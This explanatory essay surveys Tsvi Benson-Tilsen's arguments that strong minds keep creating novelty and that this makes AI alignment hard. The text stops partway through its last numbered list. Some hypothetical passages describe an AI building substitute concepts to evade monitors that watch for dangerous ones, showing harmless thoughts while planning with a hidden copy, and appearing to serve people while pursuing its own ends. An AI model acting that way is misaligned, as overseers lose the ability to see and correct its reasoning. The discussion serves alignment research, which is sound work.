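# Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's argument that strong minds keep generating novelty, and why this makes alignment hard

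## Background to January 2023: How new ideas change a mind

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's argument about novelty concerns AI alignment, the study of how to make artificial intelligence pursue the ends its makers intend. He argues that a mind (any system, human or artificial, that gains and uses understanding) becomes very capable by creating understanding that is new to it, and that it keeps doing so for as long as it runs. Some of this new understanding changes the mind's own concepts and structure. An understanding of the mind, or a constraint on it, that people framed in today's concepts may then no longer hold. Benson-Tilsen made this argument in essays between January and March 2023 and restated it in 2024. He describes several of the 2023 essays as closer to research notes than to finished exposition.

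According to the Foresight Institute's profile page *Tsvi Benson-Tilsen*, he is a mathematician who worked on "Logical Induction", a theory of how to hold uncertain beliefs about mathematical statements, and joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in June 2017. MIRI is a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Mother Jones (2026) reported that after seven years there he concluded that he was not smart enough to solve the problem and that nobody else was yet either. In late 2024, it reported, he founded the Berkeley Genomics Project to build a case for editing the genes of human embryos, partly in the hope that smarter humans might solve it.

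### Goals and the concepts they depend on

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines alignment as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values. It adds that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour, which developers can at least test before a release. Benson-Tilsen's argument is mostly about goals and values, and what happens to them as the system that holds them learns.

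An ontology, in this literature, is the set of concepts that a mind, or someone observing it, uses to describe the world. Before Benson-Tilsen's essays, Peter de Blanc (2011) raised the same worry in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. He pointed out that programmers have to state an agent's goal in some ontology, and that a powerful agent will sooner or later replace its ontology with a better one. The old goal may then have no clear meaning, which he called an ontological crisis. His example is an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, understood in terms of the movement of atoms. If the agent moves to a quantum description of the world, in which atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, it needs a new way to tell which states are good.

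One solution is to define the goal over the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same whatever theory the agent holds. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because people who build agents care about the outside world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for it, which the agent may try to manipulate. He instead looked for a way to translate between the old and new ontologies. Suppose a utility function U assigns a number to each state of the old ontology, and a map φ takes each state of the new ontology to a state of the old one, or to a probability distribution over several. The agent can then score a new state by translating it through φ and applying U to the result.

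De Blanc tried this on a toy case. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to be at the right end. It then learns the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program searched for the pair of maps, new to old and old to new, that let each model best reproduce the other's movements and observations. The best of ten runs matched each end with the same end of the old corridor, the second new cell with the second old one, and the fourth new cell with the third old one. The new middle cell had no counterpart, so the program split it almost evenly between the two old inner cells (0.503 and 0.496). The translated goal still gave a utility of 1 to the right end and 0 to every other cell.

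The goal survived because the right end stands out in both models. If the goal had been to stand in the third of the four cells, the same map would have given the agent full marks in the new model's fourth cell and about half marks in its middle cell, a preference no programmer chose. De Blanc called the method ad hoc, and it is intractable for large ontologies.

Fourteen years later, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) gave a more general answer in *Natural Latents*. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different hidden variables. They prove that Alice can be sure her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's turns out to be, exactly when hers meets two conditions. Once its value is known, the parts of the observed system must carry no further information about one another, and each part alone must be enough to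 determine the value. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions, at least approximately. Every well-separated chunk has the same temperature, and given that temperature, the detailed state of one chunk gives no information about the state of another.

So the quantity in de Blanc's example may well survive a change of physical theory. But the result applies only if both theories make the same predictions about the observations in question and divide them into the same parts, and some systems have no variable that qualifies. The theorem also shows only that a translation exists, not where to find it in an actual AI. Temperature passes the two tests, but it is much less clear that fairness or kindness would.

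### Four ways for something to be new

De Blanc dealt with the replacement of one whole ontology by another. Most of what a mind learns is less drastic, and on 10 January 2023 Benson-Tilsen completed an essay that sorts new understanding by how it connects to what the mind already has. The essay uses terms from *Structure, creativity, and novelty*, which he published online as tsvibt (2022). An "element" is any piece of a mind at any level: a concept, a skill, a memory, a goal, a habit of inference. Novelty is understanding that is new to a mind and does not readily translate into what it already has. Creativity is the process of making novelty for oneself, as opposed to copying it from a teacher or a book. A mind can also encounter novelty without acquiring it, as when someone watches a car drive off without knowing about gears or how hot gas pushes a piston.

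Endosystemic novelty ("within the system") is the mildest kind. The new piece connects to the old ones in the same way they connect to each other. When a language gains a word, speakers can inflect it and build sentences with it straight away, because the grammar already has a place for words. When a programmer adds a function, the rest of the code can call it like any other. Benson-Tilsen thinks most things people ordinarily call new ideas are of this kind. Endosystemic novelty can also be something a person couldn't put into words, such as the series of motions they use to lock the front door on the way out. If the keys move to another pocket, one motion changes and the rest stay the same.

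Diasystemic novelty ("throughout the system") is a coherent pattern of shifts in many existing elements, or in the relations between them, rather than a single new element. In a language, a change of grammar is an example, because it alters how speakers use words they already had. In a program, an example is refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it computes. A programmer might move from a style built around objects to one built around functions, in a way that brings out some underlying structure. His best example is from the history of mathematics. A mathematician who writes x² − x + 1 = 0, where predecessors wrote a sentence about a desired quantity and its square, has learned nothing new about that equation but will approach nearly every equation differently.

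Benson-Tilsen compares these two kinds to directions in space. For example, suppose four axes represent four elements of a mind. The step (1, 0, 0, 0) lies along the first axis. Its dot product with that axis, which measures how far the step goes in the axis's direction, is 1, and its dot product with each of the others is 0. The step (½, ½, ½, ½) is just as long, since the squares of its coordinates add up to 4 × ¼ = 1, but its dot product with every axis is ½. With 10,000 axes, a step of the same length spread evenly over all of them would have a dot product of only 1/100 with each. Someone watching the axes one at a time could easily mistake the mind's movement for noise.

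The choice of axes also matters. They can be rotated so that (½, ½, ½, ½) lies along a single axis and (1, 0, 0, 0) moves equally along all four. By analogy, whether a change counts as endosystemic or diasystemic depends partly on the concepts used to describe the mind. The analogy fails in at least one way, because a new word adds an axis to a language rather than moving the language along an existing one.

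The remaining two kinds are less connected to the bulk of the mind. Parasystemic novelty ("alongside the system") forms a cluster whose parts are tightly connected to each other but only loosely connected to everything else. Examples are scientific jargon within a language and a library of ready-made code that a program uses, especially if the programmer modifies the library. Ectosystemic novelty ("on or outside the system") hardly connects at all and does not form or extend such a cluster. One example is a foreign language that someone comes across. Another is a program that sends a request to another system through an API, the fixed set of commands that system accepts, and gets an answer without taking in anything of how the other system works.

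Benson-Tilsen also applies these categories to whole AI designs. In his view, Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services, a proposal in which separate components handle separate tasks, would be a mind made entirely of parasystemic novelty. Benson-Tilsen describes Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that weighs every computable hypothesis, as made of ectosystemic novelty, because a new hypothesis interacts with the others only when the method compares how well they have predicted.

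A reader's comment about pidgins, the makeshift speech of people who lack a common language, led Benson-Tilsen to be more exact about these outer kinds. The reader took a pidgin to be a small parasystemic system, an interface that children later fill out into a creole, which is a full language. Benson-Tilsen, who admitted to knowing very little about pidgins, doubted that a pidgin is stable enough to be a system. Speakers coin phrases as they need them, and most of the phrases vanish, but the ability to coin them lasts. This activity loosely connects the two established languages, so that each goes from being ectosystemic to being parasystemic relative to the other. On this reading, the label always describes how one system relates to another, and it can change as the two interact more. He suggested another word, "systemopoetic", for a creole, which starts a new system with no larger one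 to join.

Benson-Tilsen means the four kinds of novelty to overlap, and he is unsure whether the move from Newtonian to quantum mechanics is diasystemic, at least for most people. De Blanc used this example, and people who write about ontological crises often cite it, which would make it a diasystemic change. But someone who learns quantum mechanics keeps an everyday sense of how objects move, keeps Newtonian mechanics, and adds the new theory as another tightly connected body of thought with its own uses. That is closer to parasystemic novelty. If de Blanc's agent learned physics this way, it would still have atoms and temperature in one of its subsystems, and its goal would still refer to something there. The difficulty would instead arise when different subsystems would lead it to act differently.

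How often a mind can escape like this depends on whether diasystemic novelty must change the whole mind, or whether one can "think in two languages at the same time". Benson-Tilsen leaves this question open. He mentions the psychologist Jean Piaget, who distinguished assimilation, in which a child fits a new experience into existing schemes, from accommodation, in which the schemes change. But he draws no conclusion from this distinction. Bilingual people are some evidence that two grammars can coexist in one mind. Symbolic algebra suggests the opposite, since few people who have mastered the notation still reason without it.

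Benson-Tilsen also guesses at how AI systems would acquire diasystemic novelty. What humanity has written down may be enough to make an agent extremely powerful, if the agent could gather all of it and put it to use. The missing part would then be mostly diasystemic, a matter of how the pieces work together. He expects AI systems to acquire it more by creating endosystemic pieces of their own than by reading about it, but he gives no evidence for this.

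### The voyage of novelty

A week later, on 17 January, he considered what it would mean for an AI to gather novelty on humanity's behalf. He calls this a voyage of novelty, a long creative search through ideas and ways of thinking that humans do not yet have. He thinks people would want such a voyage because the reason to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental work as well as humans, is to understand things nobody yet understands.

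Tsvibt had made the same claim in 2022, but wrote then that it might be false because solving some large search problem, comparable to playing Go well or designing a protein by raw search, could conceivably be enough to end the period of acute risk. He did not know how to point to such a problem. A reader of that earlier essay objected that people mainly want AGI to do what they already do, faster and more cheaply. That seems at least half right as an account of commercial demand. A system that does known work at lower cost has less need to generate novelty, so the argument applies most strongly to AI that people build to make discoveries.

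Which of the four kinds a novelty belongs to depends on whose mind is considered. Suppose an AI works out designs for molecular machines and, along the way, a new organisation of its thinking that produces such designs quickly. For the AI, the designs are endosystemic novelty and the new organisation is diasystemic. For the people who receive the designs, all of it is ectosystemic. It remains separate from what they know, and they deal with it through a narrow interface, as they would with a foreign language. Benson-Tilsen allows one exception, where humans follow along and acquire the understanding themselves.

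Researchers have measured following along in chess. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself and became better than any human. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched its internal activity for directions that separate the lines of play it prefers from inferior ones. They kept only those that an earlier, weaker version of the program could learn from examples, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because human games expressed those concepts about as well as AlphaZero's did. Four grandmasters, all past or present holders of world championship titles, tried puzzles built on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions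 and 24 of 51 after. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2.

Four players is a small sample, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the exercise may have primed them to look for counterintuitive moves. Still, some of what had been ectosystemic for the grandmasters probably became part of their own thinking. Conditions favoured this, because the network was fixed, so its concepts did not change, and the filters discarded any concept that a second network could not learn.

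People can also stay safe without following along. Benson-Tilsen calls structure "hand-holdable" if humans can easily enough keep a mind's discovery and use of it from becoming dangerous, and he gives several overlapping reasons why that might be so. The structure may hardly matter, like knowledge of an obscure species of grass. People may be able to isolate it by limiting the information that passes between it and the rest of the mind, though he thinks this is precarious because the rest of the mind may rebuild the same structure. They may understand it completely, as humans understand what a coffee cup is. Or its own nature may limit it, as with AlphaZero. No human understands exactly why the program makes a particular move, but nobody needs to for safety, because it only plays a narrow kind of game.

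Conversely, people cannot safely oversee some of the understanding they have. Benson-Tilsen's example is the intuitive know-how that gets a crowd to stop thinking critically and band together against a scapegoat. Theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and want, is manageable at human strength, but he expects a much stronger version to bring deeper and more widespread manipulation. Harmless pieces can also be dangerous in combination. If there were a way to build a nuclear weapon from junk in a garage, each fact in the recipe might be harmless by itself. He concedes that hand-holdability may therefore be a property of whole minds, which would make judging structures one by one much less useful, and he calls the idea unrefined.

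Humans also rely on a lot of structure they have never described. A person can walk, for example, without knowing how. Benson-Tilsen uses "dark matter" for structure that people know only through what it produces, and the processes by which humans form concepts are another example. He guesses that most dark matter is diasystemic, and he thinks it tends to be more powerful than the concepts it produces. An AI that had human concepts would need some machinery to generate them. That machinery might be quite unlike the human kind, and it might be easy to scale up.

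He contrasts AlphaZero with the practice of science. The rules of chess determine in advance everything a chess program will have to deal with. Scientists, however, rearrange their own thinking to describe a growing range of phenomena whose limits nobody can specify beforehand. An AI that tried to discover what humans do not yet understand would have to do science.

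## January 2023: Why a strong mind does not stop creating

Benson-Tilsen doubts that people could let a very capable AI do science for a while, then stop it from learning anything further, keep its discoveries and go on using it unchanged. He gives his reasons in *A strong mind continues its trajectory of creativity*, which he completed on 29 January 2023. He grants that people can shut an AI down altogether, at least until it is able to prevent them and wants to. The essay is about stopping an AI's improvement while it keeps running.

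His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A highly capable mind became capable by gaining a great deal of understanding.
2. If it is far more capable than the minds around it, it cannot have copied that understanding from them, so it must have created much of it.
3. Something about such a mind therefore leads it to create understanding. He calls this being on a "trajectory of creativity".
4. The trajectory probably carries the mind much further than the point at which it became highly capable.
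5. Whatever drives the trajectory is hard to separate from the mind's ordinary operation.
6. So the mind goes on creating for as long as it operates.

### Copying and creating

One reader said they did not understand the claim about a trajectory well enough to evaluate it, and asked Benson-Tilsen to expand on it. He replied that if a mind comes to understand a lot, there is probably some compact reason why. It might have copied the understanding from other minds. But if it is much more capable than they are, and much greater capability requires much more understanding, then copying cannot be the reason and something else must be. He calls that situation a "trajectory of creativity".

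The elimination depends on its assumption about capability. A mind could outdo everyone around it just by working faster, or by running as a million copies, without understanding anything they don't. It could also copy from many minds. An AI that had absorbed every medical journal would know more medicine than any doctor, even though every fact it knew came from doctors. One answer draws on Benson-Tilsen's earlier guess that written knowledge mostly lacks diasystemic novelty. If he is right, an AI that worked out how the pieces fit together would be creating something, even if it had copied each piece.

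Raymond Arnold similarly argued, in a forum exchange included in *All of TsviBT's Comments + Replies*, that creativity is mostly a matter of combining concepts. He thinks really smart people have more raw speed, better building blocks and a more efficient search for the useful ones. If he is right, a mind that surpasses its surroundings still has to create, since a new combination can be something nobody understood before. But the source of its creativity would be less mysterious than Benson-Tilsen supposes, and perhaps easier to find and switch off.

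Even if a mind became strong by creating, it might have stopped creating once people finished building it. AlphaZero, for example, did its creating during training, and the finished program plays just as well without learning anything more. Benson-Tilsen therefore needs a reason to think that a strong mind still contains the source of its creativity.

### Where new structure comes from

He calls that source the *ex quo*, Latin for "out of which". An ex quo is proximal if new structure comes out of it directly, and distal if it acts through something else. When a scientist has an idea, the proximal ex quo is the state of their mind at that moment, including the undescribed machinery that helps produce ideas. Human evolution is a distal ex quo, because it produced the brains that have the ideas. The development of the scientist's own brain lies somewhere in between.

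Stopping a distal source of novelty doesn't necessarily stop a proximal one. If human genes never changed again, scientists would still make discoveries. To stop the scientists, someone would have to interfere with their thinking, and the available methods are crude. Benson-Tilsen mentions sedatives and punishing creativity, both of which suppress some of a person's creativity and leave some of their other abilities working.

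Training a neural network is also a distal source. Developers set up a search that adjusts the network's internal numbers in many small steps, each tending to improve its performance. The features that build up inside the network determine which further adjustments will help, so they are a more proximal source. Benson-Tilsen exempted the AI systems of early 2023 from his conclusion because nearly all their creativity depended on the search, which developers could end.

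One reader took this as an argument that such technology is not on a path to strong minds at all. The reader objected that this would be like noticing that humans stay about as smart when evolution stops and concluding that they will never become much smarter. Benson-Tilsen liked the comparison but denied holding that thesis. He replied that evolution made creatures that themselves work out how to solve problems, which is why science would continue if evolution stopped. If neural networks ever become strong minds, he argued, it will be because training found a network with a similar process inside it. Much of the network's most advanced ability would then have come from that process and not directly from training, so pausing training would not stop the process.

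This reply is clearer than the essay about what would have to be true. It also makes the claim conditional, since a developer could in principle produce a very capable system without any such internal process. Benson-Tilsen gives three considerations against that possibility in the essay, introducing them with "I suspect" and calling them "gestures at why".

### Why running a mind might keep it creating

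People can make a thing without understanding how it works. Someone who set up an evolutionary process that led to humans would not learn from that how humans do science. Similarly, developers who know how to train a good network may know very little about how its abilities came together. So they might produce a mind with its own source of creativity and not know which part of it to switch off.

He also thinks that a strong mind must build its own ways of learning. Nobody understands creativity well enough to write its source down explicitly, so if people do make a strong mind, they will have made something that found the source for itself. Its methods of learning will be mixed in with everything else it learns. He adds that learning beyond a certain point has to be "online", meaning that it happens while the mind is in use. The same elements then serve present skills and help to produce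 new ones, much as the parts of well-kept software do their job and are also easy to understand, modify and extend. This would make the two functions very hard to separate. But the essay offers no argument that advanced learning has to be online, and a mind could conceivably alternate between periods of learning and periods of fixed operation.

Benson-Tilsen's most developed argument is that ordinary use of concepts already involves creation, because a mind keeps meeting new situations and has to adapt its concepts to them. In chess, "good development" means bringing the pieces out quickly to squares where they can be active. The phrase doesn't determine a move, so the player has to look at the specific position and see which pieces are blocked, by what, and how much it matters. In his example, the best move blocks the player's own bishop, because it prevents an important plan of the opponent's.

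In the Queen's Gambit Declined, a common chess opening, Black moves the pawn in front of the king forward one square, which shuts in a bishop. In return, if White captures Black's central pawn, Black can recapture with the other pawn and still have one in the centre. A player who works this out has chosen a move, which is ordinary operation, and has also learned that, in development, a firm centre can be worth a badly placed bishop for a while. Benson-Tilsen thinks that working out the consequences of a general idea in this way makes up a substantial part of creative work.

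His other long example is the origin of phonetic writing. The rebus principle is to write a word with pictures of things whose names sound like it, as when drawings of a bee and a leaf together stand for "belief". He writes that Mesopotamian cuneiform, Egyptian hieroglyphs, Chinese oracle bone script and Mayan script all began as mixtures. Some signs stood for words, some stood for sounds, and others worked in pairs, with one sign for the general category and one for the sound. To write "speaking", a scribe might combine the sign for "mouth" with the sign for a word that begins with the same sound as "speaking".

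Benson-Tilsen speculates that these scripts grew out of many small solutions to the practical problem of recording a particular bit of speech with the signs at hand, and that at no step did a scribe clearly stop using existing signs and start inventing new ones. As an extreme case, he cites the belief that Canaanite slaves created a consonantal alphabet by letting a sign stand for the first sound of a word. For instance, a picture of a house came to stand for *b*, the first sound of *bet*, the Canaanite word for house.

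Both examples make it plausible that using an idea and extending it are often one activity, but they are weaker evidence that this activity never runs out. Egyptian scribes used their script every day for about three thousand years and never gave up its mixture of word signs and sound signs, and it was outsiders who created the simpler alphabet. The history of writing also shows how much depends on keeping the results, since a scribe who improvised a rebus but then smashed the tablet and forgot about it would have added nothing to the script.

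Smaller examples in the essay show how a mind keeps its results. To reuse a solution, a mind has to record when the solution is relevant, and other parts of the mind then adjust to its presence. A child who knows shoelaces only as floppy things sticking out of a shoe will, while fiddling with them, naturally add to that concept that pulling one end outward pulls the other inward. Mathematicians repeatedly made the concept of a function broader or more abstract, but they kept much of its character, such as the fact that one function's output can be another's input.

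### Whether creation and operation can come apart

Psychologists distinguish crystallised intelligence, the use of knowledge and skills a person already has, from fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems. Benson-Tilsen ends his list by saying he is not claiming that the two are the same, "just that pulling them apart would require understanding more". This makes their inseparability sound like a fact about what people currently know. His points that makers need not understand what they make and that nobody can write down the source of creativity are also about what people know. Only his claims about online learning and everyday use are about minds themselves.

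Yet the essay's final step begins, "If a mind's operation and creativity can't be separated", and everything before it supports only the weaker claim that they are hard to separate. If the difficulty comes from ignorance, the conclusion is that people who built a strong mind today would not know how to stop it creating. That would still be a serious problem for anyone about to build one, but research might solve it.

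Benson-Tilsen considers one way of separating them, in which a mind does the creative work that each new situation demands and then remembers none of it, so nothing accumulates. He calls this imaginable but "a delicate, probably unnatural carving". Human amnesia is some evidence that it is possible. In 1953 surgeons removed parts of both of Henry Molaison's temporal lobes to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards he could hold a conversation and do crosswords, but he formed almost no lasting memories. The separation was incomplete, since he still got better with practice at tracing a shape he could see only in a mirror. But he could not have carried out a research project that lasted longer than his memory.

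A reader of the essay objected that neural networks seem to do a great deal of reasoning that they then throw away, so perhaps the separation is neither delicate nor unnatural. Benson-Tilsen, who comments as TsviBT, replied that humans do something crucial to their intelligence when they perform certain language tasks, and that a language model doesn't do it even when it performs those tasks well. On this view, the networks never did the relevant kind of work, so they aren't throwing it away. He has explained elsewhere that a mind with a deep understanding of an idea can find new instances of it, reshape it in response to new claims about it, and draw out what new evidence implies for it.

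The reply protects the argument but makes it harder to test. If good performance doesn't show that a system is doing the crucial work, then a system that retains nothing can't count against the claim, however well it performs. The reader's observation does show that a system can do much useful reasoning without accumulating its results. But the essay is about minds that go far beyond human understanding, and the observation doesn't show that a system could get that far in the same way.

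Commenters then discussed whether anyone would want to keep the two apart. One thought that long-term memory is a very natural improvement to a system based on a language model because it is useful for almost any goal, that comparable performance would be hard to get without it, and that such systems would start to add it themselves as they became more capable. Someone pointed out in reply that memory can also accumulate weirdness, and that Microsoft had shortened conversations with its Bing chatbot for this reason, even though the underlying technology could stay coherent for longer. The first commenter's point is probably a better reason to expect continued creation than anything in the essay about the nature of minds, because it holds even if the separation is technically easy. It is also easier to overturn, since developers can accept a weaker system.

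### How far the trajectory goes

A strong mind that never stops creating may still not get much further. Suppose its first year of creation adds one unit of capability, and each later year adds half as much as the year before. The total never reaches 2. If the second year instead adds 1/2, the third 1/3, the fourth 1/4 and so on, the total grows without limit, but it is only about 14.4 after a million years. If every year adds a full unit, the total after a million years is a million. The mind creates without end in all three cases, so the claim that its trajectory "probably carries the mind much further" needs separate support.

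The essay gives very little argument that a strong mind keeps creating. The best case for it is that the source of creativity is still there when a mind becomes highly capable, and nothing suggests that the limit lies just past that point. In particular, there is no obvious reason to think the human level is a ceiling. This is a reasonable extrapolation, but it supports conclusions about the next stretch of progress better than conclusions about the distant future.

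In a later short post, Benson-Tilsen cautioned people who expect AGI very soon because some loop is about to close. He compared AI progress to incremental games, in which the player buys upgrades that make it quicker to earn the next upgrade. Each breakthrough in such a game feels as though it will unlock unbounded growth, but its value quickly saturates and the player is stuck again at a slightly higher level. He said he still fairly strongly believes that a closed loop can set off runaway improvement, but that people set too low a bar for what would do so. He expected the comparison to break down eventually, but not necessarily the first time or the fifth.

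One reply used numbers to show how progress could stop. If it takes an intelligence of 1 to get from level 1 to level 2, but an intelligence of 2.5 to get from level 2 to level 3, then progress stops at level 2. A defender of the essay could answer that a mind far beyond its surroundings has already got past several points where it might have stopped, which is some evidence that it can get past more. This answer is weaker for a system that has so far made only one impressive breakthrough.

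The argument also does not give a speed or a date, and Benson-Tilsen is sceptical of people who are confident about either. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* he reported that a colleague, Abram, put the probability of fast, unbounded self-improvement by 2029 at around 50%. Benson-Tilsen said he still did not understand how anyone had become confident that AGI would come soon.

The direction of the change is also open. A strong mind's new understanding might be about molecules or about the mind itself, and its goals might or might not change as it learns. The conclusion would even be true of a mind that gained only endosystemic novelty, such as one that kept proving new theorems in a notation it never changed. People who understood how that mind worked at the start could probably keep understanding it.

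## March 2023 to June 2024: Why continuing change makes alignment hard

In *The fraught voyage of aligned novelty*, completed on 11 March 2023, Benson-Tilsen explained why he expects a strong mind to be much harder to follow than one that only proves theorems. In his account, a strong mind's parts change while it runs, and its thoughts become foreign to people. Much of what it understands is not explicit even to itself, and few conclusions about it hold across the situations it may later be in.

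### Changing parts and unfamiliar thoughts

The philosopher Otto Neurath compared scientists to sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea because they can never take it apart in dry dock and rebuild it from the best components. According to History and Philosophy of the Language Sciences' *Otto Neurath's Isotype and his philosophy of language* (2013), he meant that science has no fully secure statements to begin from. Benson-Tilsen applies the image to a mind that changes its concepts and habits while it is using them. Some of these are never finished, so an observer who understands them today may have to grow in similar ways to keep understanding them. Diasystemic novelty changes many of the mind's concepts and habits at once. If the mind uses its abilities on itself, it will probably also change any of its properties that it rejects on examination.

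The ship image makes change seem less alarming than Benson-Tilsen's argument does. Sailors can replace only a few planks at a time or the ship sinks, so someone on board could keep track by watching each repair. That person would lose track only if the repairs came very fast or if one repair affected most of the planks at once, and Benson-Tilsen expects both kinds of change in a strong mind.

People normally follow each other's thinking by a method Benson-Tilsen had described in *Gemini modeling* (2022). Suppose Alice usually eats Cheerios for breakfast, but today she comes downstairs and doesn't go to the cupboard. Then she sees green bananas on the counter and gets out a bowl and the Cheerios. An onlooker can work out that Alice thought the Cheerios had run out and took the bananas as a sign that someone had been shopping. The onlooker does this by entertaining the same belief, "There are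 Cheerios in the cupboard", and seeing what follows from it. Predicting where a tree will fall doesn't work this way, because the observer's mind doesn't contain any part of the tree. Benson-Tilsen calls the method used with Alice gemini modeling, after the Latin for "twins", because the observer has a twin of the thing they are trying to understand.

A twin needs the right context. For example, a human gene spliced into a mouse embryo can do some of what it does in a human, because the embryo supplies much of the same context, but the gene can't play that role in a machine that only copies DNA. One commenter summarised gemini modeling as reproducing the relevant connections between a belief and the rest of a mind. Benson-Tilsen largely accepted this, but he added that the test is whether the belief would develop in the same way for Alice and the onlooker if each thought further about it,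 not whether particular connections are reproduced.

This makes the method fragile when a mind changes. Suppose an observer has correctly understood one of the mind's goals, and the mind then adopts a new decision theory (a rule for choosing actions based on goals and beliefs). The goal is the same, but it may lead to very different behaviour, just as code behaves differently if a programmer changes a function it calls. The problem compounds because each unfamiliar element becomes part of the context for the others.

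Benson-Tilsen illustrates unfamiliar thought with an outsider listening to set theorists talk about "HOD mice" and the "proper forcing axiom". The outsider can tell that they are discussing some kind of objects and proving things about them, but can't see what matters about the conclusions or check the reasoning, which may rely on unstated premises.

An outsider who understands little of the set theorists' thinking can still predict fairly well that they will stop for lunch and won't attack anyone, because in most other respects they are ordinary people. So for the argument to work, the thoughts humans can't follow must affect the elements from which people judge what a mind intends. Benson-Tilsen thinks they will, because he expects much of the novelty to be diasystemic.

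### Understanding that stays out of sight

An observer who does share a mind's concepts may still miss some of the places where it uses them. Five months earlier, *The conceptual Doppelgänger problem* (tsvibt, 2022) had described what happens when a mind has two separate elements that do overlapping work. Its example is an imagined person with a brain injury who speaks as though blind but reaches straight for the handle of a coffee cup. This person uses one understanding of cups to talk about them in general and another to reach for one, and the two are not fully integrated.

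A mind could plan around a coffee cup without using its concept of a coffee cup, for example by calculating how to move an object of a certain shape and density. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to make an AI safe by watching for dangerous concepts. If a mind is punished for thinking about something, or the part that thinks about it is cut out, Benson-Tilsen expects that the mind will by default build a substitute, which he calls a Doppelgänger, because it still needs to understand the world.

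He suggests looking for Doppelgängers by searching the mind for anything that carries much the same information as the original concept. That might catch a mind that displays harmless thoughts while doing its real planning with an exact copy of the concept. It would work less well if the second understanding were partial, spread across many skills, or put together only when needed. All of this is hypothetical, and the essay has no measurements of how often it happens.

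Doppelgängers also hide what a mind might discover next. Before mathematicians had the concept of a group, they studied several of its precursors separately, including rearrangements of the roots of an equation and symmetries of geometric figures. Once they saw what these had in common, they had a rich new theory. It would have been hard to infer from any of the precursors, and someone who had learned exactly how mathematicians were using each one would still not have foreseen it.

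Even good practical knowledge of a mind can go out of date in this way. Benson-Tilsen knows that his plumber can fix a shutoff valve and can't soundproof a room. He doesn't know how the valve repair works, but he knows enough to hire the plumber. If the plumber learned a lot about other things, though, some of the old skills would combine with the new knowledge, and Benson-Tilsen would be wrong about what the plumber can do.

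### What an observer can still predict

Benson-Tilsen uses "comprehend" to mean knowing an element well enough that some conclusions about it will hold in a very wide range of future contexts. He thinks this is rarely possible for a particular action, because any part of a mind might affect it. But he grants several exceptions, which matter because people could be safe from a mind without being able to predict most of what it does.

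One is the chess champion Garry Kasparov. His view of a position keeps changing as he has new ideas about it. A weaker player can't predict his moves but can still predict that he will win. This prediction is possible because the rules of chess define winning, and everyone knows that Kasparov is trying to win. His games were a much worse guide to what he would do in Russian politics after he retired from professional chess in 2005.

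Another exception is a reasoner whose beliefs obey the laws of probability. Whatever else it learns, its probabilities for a statement and for the statement's negation should add up to about 1. If it gives rain a 70% chance, it should give no rain about 30%. One can also prove that its beliefs will probably end up correct, given a broad enough set of starting hypotheses and some further assumptions. But these guarantees don't cover what the reasoner will do with its beliefs.

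The most useful exception for alignment is an agent that wants some outcome X and nothing else. An observer might understand none of its ideas and still know that it will use them all to pursue X. Benson-Tilsen says this comes "by assumption". People would have to establish that the agent wants X, wants nothing else and will continue to want only X. According to de Blanc's work, X also has to keep its meaning when the agent changes its ontology. Benson-Tilsen also warns that such regularities are provisional, since a mind that changes enough may stop being the sort of thing they describe.

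### Agency and values

Benson-Tilsen expects the mind to become an agent, by which he roughly means a mind that pushes the world in some direction. A mind that only thought wouldn't be very dangerous. To learn a lot that is new, the mind has to investigate unfamiliar subjects on its own initiative, and he suspects that this initiative can't be separated from agency. He also thinks a mind becomes more strategically coherent as it gains understanding. An agent free to explore any subject would find the ideas that are useful for almost any purpose, such as the idea of truth in general, and he can't easily see how anything else would.

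Benson-Tilsen had considered the opposite possibility in *Possibilizing vs. actualizing*, a set of research notes from 31 December 2022. "Possibilizing" is making something possible to do, and "actualizing" is doing it. A person solving a Rubik's cube against the clock first studies it, puts it down to work out the moves, then picks it up and turns the faces. An AI that did only the first part would seem safer, because people could decide which of its plans to carry out. But the two are often mixed. People also work out moves by turning the cube, and forging a hammer is itself an action that makes it possible to build a house. He says it is not clear whether the distinction is real.

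These examples show that preparation always involves some action, but not that it has large effects on the world. A mathematician can spend decades choosing problems and following up ideas, which takes a lot of initiative, and have little effect outside mathematics. Benson-Tilsen also worries that a mind full of useful but undirected understanding would be easy to take over. He has compared it to a forest that accumulates dry wood until a spark sets it alight, where the spark is some part of the mind that starts to act strategically. One reader objected that even if such a mind as a whole doesn't push towards goals, some of its parts might, and those parts could resist the takeover.

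If a strong mind does push the world in some direction, its values determine which direction. Benson-Tilsen thinks there may be no clear boundary between a mind's values and its understanding, especially before the mind has settled on a fixed kind of world to pursue. The essay mostly asserts this, but ordinary cases make it plausible. Suppose someone who cares about animals becomes convinced that lobsters feel pain and stops boiling them. One could say that they learned a fact and kept their values, or that they now value something new, and it is hard to say what would settle the matter. If values are mixed up with understanding, everything that makes the mind's understanding hard to follow also makes its values hard to follow.

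A mind's behaviour may not reveal its ultimate ends either. Agents with very different ultimate ends have similar reasons to gather knowledge and resources first, so for a long time an AI that served people might act much like one that served its own ends. Benson-Tilsen concludes that if the voyage requires a strong kind of autonomy, people have to know the mind's ultimate ends before it starts, and know that those ends will last.

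### The argument from reflective stability

On 16 June 2024 he put the argument in a much shorter form, in a post on the page *TsviBT's Shortform*. He said that AI alignment researchers had never understood why reflective stability matters. A feature of a mind is reflectively stable if the mind keeps it even when it is able to examine and change itself. In paraphrase, the post has six steps:

1. A highly capable mind has a source of knowledge.
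2. That source involves deep change.
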